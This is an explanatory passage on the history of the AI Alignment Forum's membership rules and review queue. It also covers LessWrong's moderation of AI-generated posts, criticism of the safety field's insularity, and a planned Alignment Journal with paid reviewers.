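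Even if its standard was difficult to define, the team could have illustrated it by describing the work of a few recent members. Habryka did something close to this by telling Hase that further papers or strong references might be enough. Applicants could have used that information earlier, but Hase had to complain in public to get it. The designer ended up fairly persuaded that the Forum should be more open in Hase's sense, but did not know how to do this without too much extra work or losing other things the team valued.

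### A misleading comment box

The website made the rules harder to understand. Visitors who had not logged in saw a box for a new comment, with a submit button. If they submitted a comment, the site asked them to log in. If they logged in as a non-member, the box disappeared, with no obvious way to recover what they had written. They saw a message that an administrator had to approve them before they could comment, but no notice that they could comment on LessWrong.

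Steven Byrnes, who posted on the Forum, had noticed the box and wondered what it did. He planned to end some posts with an email address and a link to the LessWrong copy, and expected to have to disguise the link because the Forum automatically converted LessWrong links into links to itself. Habryka said the box was a bug and promised to fix it. Another user was puzzled that an invitation-only site offered a normal sign-up process. This was intentional because promoted authors could use such accounts to reply to comments, but the site had no explanation of this either.

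One commenter could not see how anyone was confused, because an FAQ at the top of the front page described the system in detail. A member replied that they had read many posts on the Forum and never noticed the FAQ. Others argued that the site should explain the rules when people tried to sign up or comment, because someone misled by a comment box would not know to look for an FAQ. One suggested a notice under each post with a link to the LessWrong copy, though this would also make the connection between the sites more obvious.

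Because of these faults, a researcher who followed a link to the Forum, tried to comment and failed would reasonably conclude that outsiders could not take part. The same member thought that such a person would not think of commenting on LessWrong, and that doing so would feel low-status if they did. Habryka said that commenting there was still far easier than responding to a published paper, but agreed that the team had explained the system poorly.

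### The proposed submission button

Although Habryka had begun by arguing against submission queues, Hase's request for practical changes produced a proposal for one. Non-members who logged in to the Forum would see buttons for submitting a post or a comment. A small box would explain what happened next:

1. The submission would appear on LessWrong immediately, where anyone could discuss it and the author could share it.
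2. It would also enter a review queue. An administrator would decide within three business days whether to accept it to the Forum, using the reaction on LessWrong as a guide, and would give a one-sentence reason for any rejection.
3. Until then, the author would see a badge on the LessWrong copy saying that it was awaiting review.
4. Administrators might later invite people who had taken part in this way to become full members.

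This gave Hase an explicit way to ask for promotion, a deadline and a reason for any refusal. It also kept the immediate feedback that Habryka valued. Habryka thought the team could probably manage the work but would reverse the change if it could not. When another user proposed letting members share the reviewing, as users do on the programming site Stack Overflow, Habryka preferred that the team do it for a few months first and learn what went wrong.

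The proposal did not solve the problem of LessWrong's reputation. Hase had not wanted the review to appear only on LessWrong, but a rejected submission would appear only there. Habryka considered letting authors choose to publish on the Forum or nowhere, but expected this to be messy and complicated. Under the rules that the AI Alignment Forum now shows to non-members, every submission still goes to LessWrong, accepted or not.

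## The review queue and the years since (August 2021 to December 2026)

In August 2021, a few months after Hase's complaint, the LessWrong team opened a review queue on much the same terms as Habryka had proposed in reply. It announced the change in *Welcome & FAQ!*, a rewrite of the 2018 FAQ. When a non-member writes a post or comment on the Forum, the software publishes it on LessWrong immediately. Within three days, the administrators either accept it for the Forum or send at least one sentence of explanation. The team told authors that the administrators will probably accept a piece if several members are already discussing it on LessWrong.

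After submitting, the author sees a message from the AI Alignment Forum that repeats these terms, and can follow pending submissions on their profile page. The form handles only new writing, so authors who want the team to consider an existing LessWrong post still have to ask through the chat button or by email.

The queue met Hase's main request, because every submission was now supposed to get a decision. A notice on the site also explained what would happen to non-members' writing, which the old comment box had not done.

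The queue works better for posts than for conversation. A non-member who corrects a mistake in a Forum post may wait three days for the correction to appear there, and by then the members may have moved on. The FAQ has no figures for submissions, acceptances or delays, so outsiders cannot check how often the team meets its deadline.

### The bar for membership

The team made it easier to submit work but no easier to become a member. In the FAQ, it said direct participation was for "deeply established researchers" and warned that the membership would not grow quickly. People who worked on alignment professionally might not qualify, even if their work was excellent. The team would probably invite them only after several existing members were excited to see their work. It gave the same reason Habryka had given Hase, which was that members can promote other people's writing.

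This is more guidance than Chris_Leong found in 2019, and a professional researcher who reads it will at least not take silence for an oversight. But the team did not specify how many members had to be excited or how they should show it. MIRI's old forum had required two members to press a button, though only to publish an outsider's link.

The team also wanted researchers to be able to trust that everything they read on the Forum would interest them, "even at the expense of some false negatives", meaning good work that the Forum would miss. Hase and Habryka had disagreed about how many good contributors the rules kept out, and the team chose to tolerate some losses without knowing the number. Readers lose fairly little, because the rejected work is still on LessWrong, but that is little comfort to authors like Hase.

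In the FAQ, the team did not name the members of the Forum's independent board, describe any of its decisions or explain how a rejected author could reach it. The board may work well in private, but its value as a safeguard for outsiders is hard to assess.

As of November 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's copy of the FAQ still gives a membership of 50 to 100, the same range as in 2018. This is weak evidence that the number has stayed the same, because the team has hardly updated the page. It still describes the Forum's third birthday as upcoming and uses the old name Open Philanthropy. One reader who had started with the FAQ in late 2021 found the first series on its reading list a confusing introduction to the field. Another pointed out that the list contained nothing on interpretability, Hase's subject. The team agreed that the list needed updating, and one team member hoped to spend more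 time on the Forum soon.

### Whether to keep the Forum at all

In a 2023 discussion of what LessWrong should expect of newcomers, one user found it odd that Forum submissions automatically went to LessWrong, because LessWrong's expectations would then apply to alignment researchers too. The user thought it strange to ask people to read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, before they could post about the inner workings of neural networks.

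Habryka replied that the team had never meant the Forum to be the central place for all alignment discussion. When it opened, nearly everyone in the field had read the Sequences, and the team simply wanted a public place to talk. The field had since grown much larger, and Habryka rather wished it had another forum, so that LessWrong would be freer to shape its own culture. Habryka expected changes in the coming months, and said the team could rename the Forum, start a broader and more independent one, or close it and let other people fill the gap.

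This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ, in which the team had called the Forum a "single online hub" and hoped it would become the field's archive and library. A high bar for membership is easier to defend if the Forum is one venue among several than if it holds the whole field's records. By 2023, Habryka was defending the more modest aim of being one such venue, but the FAQ still described the Forum as the field's hub.

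A non-member in the same discussion complained that decent AI posts on LessWrong were getting lost in the noise. The user wanted a site between the two for long, rough drafts, and added, "I'm not even allowed to post on alignmentforum!" The review queue had been open for more than a year, so the user either did not know about it or did not count submitting to it as being allowed to post. The user gave several neglected posts as examples, but withdrew one after another commenter said they had read it and thought it was bad. Not every low score was an oversight, then, though the other posts may have deserved more attention.

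None of Habryka's three possibilities seems to have happened. Lightcone still listed the Forum among its projects in December 2025, and the site kept its name and rules through November 2026.

### More writing to sort through

The Forum depends on LessWrong to bring in new authors, and LessWrong has become much harder to moderate. Lightcone Infrastructure reported in its December 2025 fundraising appeal that new content had more than tripled that year and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated writing. Chatbots were recommending LessWrong to hundreds or thousands of people a day as a good place to discuss AI, and helping some of them write their submissions. The team rebuilt its moderation tools, which cut processing time by about 40%, and tried software that detects AI-written text. If the work grew in line with the content, moderators would still have had about 1.8 times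 as much to do.

A copy of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from mid-2025 shows ten posts. Moderators had rejected seven for relying on a language model and an eighth because they could not rule out that it did. They had found the other two difficult to evaluate. The excerpts include a theory of three-dimensional time and a symbolic reasoning system that its inventor had built on top of a chatbot. An open site needs some filter against such posts, and the case for a restricted Forum is stronger than it was in 2021.

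A filter can also reject useful contributions. The rejected comments in the log include an advertisement for an editing service, but also a comment from a person who had taught a course on AI safety and alignment at Princeton, linked to the reading list and offered to share the slides. This was apparently an academic offering useful material, though the log gives no reason for the rejection and there may have been a good one.

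The notice on the AI Alignment Forum says non-members' posts will appear on LessWrong in any case, but it doesn't mention that LessWrong's moderators reject posts too. A newcomer may therefore face two reviews with different standards.

Lightcone counted 748 acceptable posts on LessWrong in November 2025, about 25 a day, though 212 came from a residency whose participants had to publish daily. Members have to find good posts before they can promote them, and even in 2019 the moderators mostly promoted posts they had already heard about. Authors who submit to the review queue do not have to rely on being noticed.

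### Evidence that the Forum helped people

Habryka argued in the appeal that the Forum had largely achieved its original goal of letting people learn alignment research without personal access to a few core researchers. Habryka estimated that in 2017 a newcomer working from public materials would have needed more than 200 hours to understand the field and begin contributing, if it was possible at all. By 2020, many people needed only 20 to 30 hours with the best writing on LessWrong. Rohin Shah wrote in 2020 that the Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

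Shah was well placed to judge but had also written some of those materials and helped to run the Forum. The rating is evidence in favor of publishing alignment research where everyone can read it. Restricted membership may have contributed if it persuaded researchers who would otherwise have stayed away to write in public, but the rating doesn't show how much was due to restricted membership and how much to the website itself.

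Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, collected broader evidence by surveying people whose work on AI safety and similar problems it considered especially promising. It asked what had drawn them into the field or made them more effective. About 200 people answered in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. For the first survey, Open Philanthropy weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, then divided each programme's cost by its total points. LessWrong cost $46 per point, compared with $88 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism together with its forum. Only SPARC, a largely volunteer-run programme, was cheaper, at $9.

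Respondents to the 2023 survey chose the four influences that had mattered most to them. About 125 chose 80,000 Hours, about 45 chose Yudkowsky's writing, and about 40 chose LessWrong, not counting his writing.

Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had worked on its grants to Lightcone, considered this good evidence that LessWrong and the Forum had influenced many careers in AI safety. Rose felt no particular affinity with LessWrong, which makes the endorsement somewhat more persuasive. But Rose warned that the method was poor at detecting harm. People were invited to take the survey because they were already doing promising work, so these programmes had probably helped them. Someone who tried to join the Forum, heard nothing and left the field would probably not have been invited.

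Rose added that a critic could accept the survey results and still think the same discussions would have gone better on another platform, which is close to Hase's position. The surveys support the claim that LessWrong and the Forum did a lot of good, but they don't show how the Forum would have compared with one that had admitted more people.

### Charges of insularity

Several critics have since described AI safety researchers as cut off from the rest of science. Most of these critics objected to the community's habits, which a different membership rule would not necessarily have changed.

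In *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023), Stephen Casper of MIT described AI safety's interpretability researchers as a small group held together by personal relationships and the Alignment Forum. He had often heard them advise junior colleagues to start projects instead of reading the literature. He had also helped write a survey of interpretability research in which only four of the 21 subsections drew substantially on this group's work, and only one covered circuits, the small sets of connected neurons that the group was best known for studying.

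Casper's most detailed example concerned neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what each neuron represents. Machine-learning researchers had been studying a closely related problem since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement". Safety researchers later took it up as "polysemanticity" and "superposition", and Casper found that two of their influential papers barely discussed the earlier work. Because the two groups used different terms for much the same problem, a newcomer who searched for one set of terms could miss work that used the other.

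Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. One who worked on value learning had noticed the same pattern there, and pointed to academic research on causal explanations of neural networks that seemed to overlap with a method safety researchers were using. Another objected that Casper was too quick to call something a reinvention because it resembled an older field. This reader added that simple problems had often led scientists to theories that worked on harder ones. Casper accepted the point about simple problems but wanted to see them lead to competitive engineering, which they had not clearly done after six years of work on circuits. A third reader thought reinventing ideas was valuable in itself, and Casper asked for the argument.

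Casper made these criticisms on the Forum, where people disputed them. The membership rule did not stop members from reading academic papers, and admitting a hundred more people with the same reading habits would have changed little. But the rule is indirectly connected to his criticisms, because members who all read the same things and invite people whose work excites them will tend to overlook good work from elsewhere. Habryka feared that roughly this had happened with Hase.

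The two groups seem to have moved closer together since then. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published in an academic machine-learning journal, lists Casper as a co-author alongside researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard and elsewhere. One joint paper does not prove that a divide has closed, but these researchers evidently did not need a common forum to find collaborators.

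A second line of criticism came from social scientists and other scholars. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examined four activities that sustain this community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It opened with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and only later notices how far the same community has shaped their career and the wider debate about AI.

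This student's problem is almost the opposite of Hase's. Ahmed and colleagues were concerned about how effectively the forums draw people in and spread the community's ideas, so opening the Forum to more authors could add to their concern. When someone shared the paper on LessWrong, the replies were about its dense paragraphs and hard-to-find main point, and nobody addressed its argument.

The paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* whose editors also criticized mainstream publishing. Hendrix (2024) reported in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the editors argued a small group of wealthy industrialists appeared to limit what computer scientists could publish. If the editors are right, moving alignment research from the Forum to ordinary conferences would replace one set of gatekeepers with another.

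The most direct criticism of the membership rule came from Transformer, a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* described the field as deliberately walled off, citing the Forum's requirement that authors earn significant trust from existing members and adding that professional work on alignment was not enough. This describes membership accurately, but the article leaves out the review queue, so readers could easily conclude that outsiders cannot publish on the Forum.

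Transformer also reported the other side's arguments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, explained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, found it much easier to work with someone familiar than to vet a stranger from the internet. Altair was talking about hiring, but the Forum's moderators also had to vet applicants, and that was easiest when they already knew the person.

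### A journal for alignment

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, and posted their answers on LessWrong in 2023. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write papers for those venues, or were too busy. One researcher replied to the post that preparing conference papers could halve the time some people had for research, and that a blog post without jargon might reach the same readers. Another objected that publication mostly benefits other people, so researchers who consider only their own costs and benefits will publish too little.

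Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay proposed a new venue in *An alignment journal*. They argued that forums were fast but did not certify quality in a way that universities recognised, while established journals and conferences did so slowly and often lacked suitable reviewers. They and three colleagues published detailed plans in April 2026. They considered feedback on the Alignment Forum and similar sites "extremely uneven and illegible", because experts rarely looked closely at anything but the most popular work. Authors had told Shimi's reviewers much the same in 2021.

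The founders' main remedy is to pay reviewers. Under one scheme in *An alignment journal*, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, finished two weeks early, would earn $1,200. If the reviewer then wrote a public summary for $300, the total would be $1,500.

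The public summary, or reviewer abstract, would appear beside the authors' own abstract. It would explain the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how the paper relates to earlier work and who should read it. This would give readers far more information than a Forum karma score or a moderator's decision to promote a post. The founders tried the idea at a 2025 conference, where they offered reviewers $200 to $400, plus $100 for an abstract, at a cost of about $850 a paper. There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over the wording, though the founders had expected it. The first reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors afterwards.

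The Alignment Journal has since named eight senior editors and seven advisers. They include people with profiles on the Forum, such as Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, and academics from neighbouring fields, such as the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe of University College London. Authors can appeal to the full board of senior editors, and an adviser can hear complaints about the editors. The Forum's FAQ mentions no appeal against a rejection from the queue.

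But the journal will not publish much of what appears on the Forum. Authors must first post a finished paper on a recognised preprint site, whereas the Forum has always welcomed half-formed ideas. The editors also plan to decline position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, surveys without "deep synthesis" and interpretability results that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. The journal might well have declined Hase's literature review too, but Hase would have known whom to ask about the decision and the grounds for it.

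Riedel and MacKinlay acknowledged in their first announcement that a badly run journal could become a bottleneck for people chasing status. The journal also began by invitation. In September 2026, the editors were asking selected authors for papers, and others with a suitable manuscript could email to request an invitation. The editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October.
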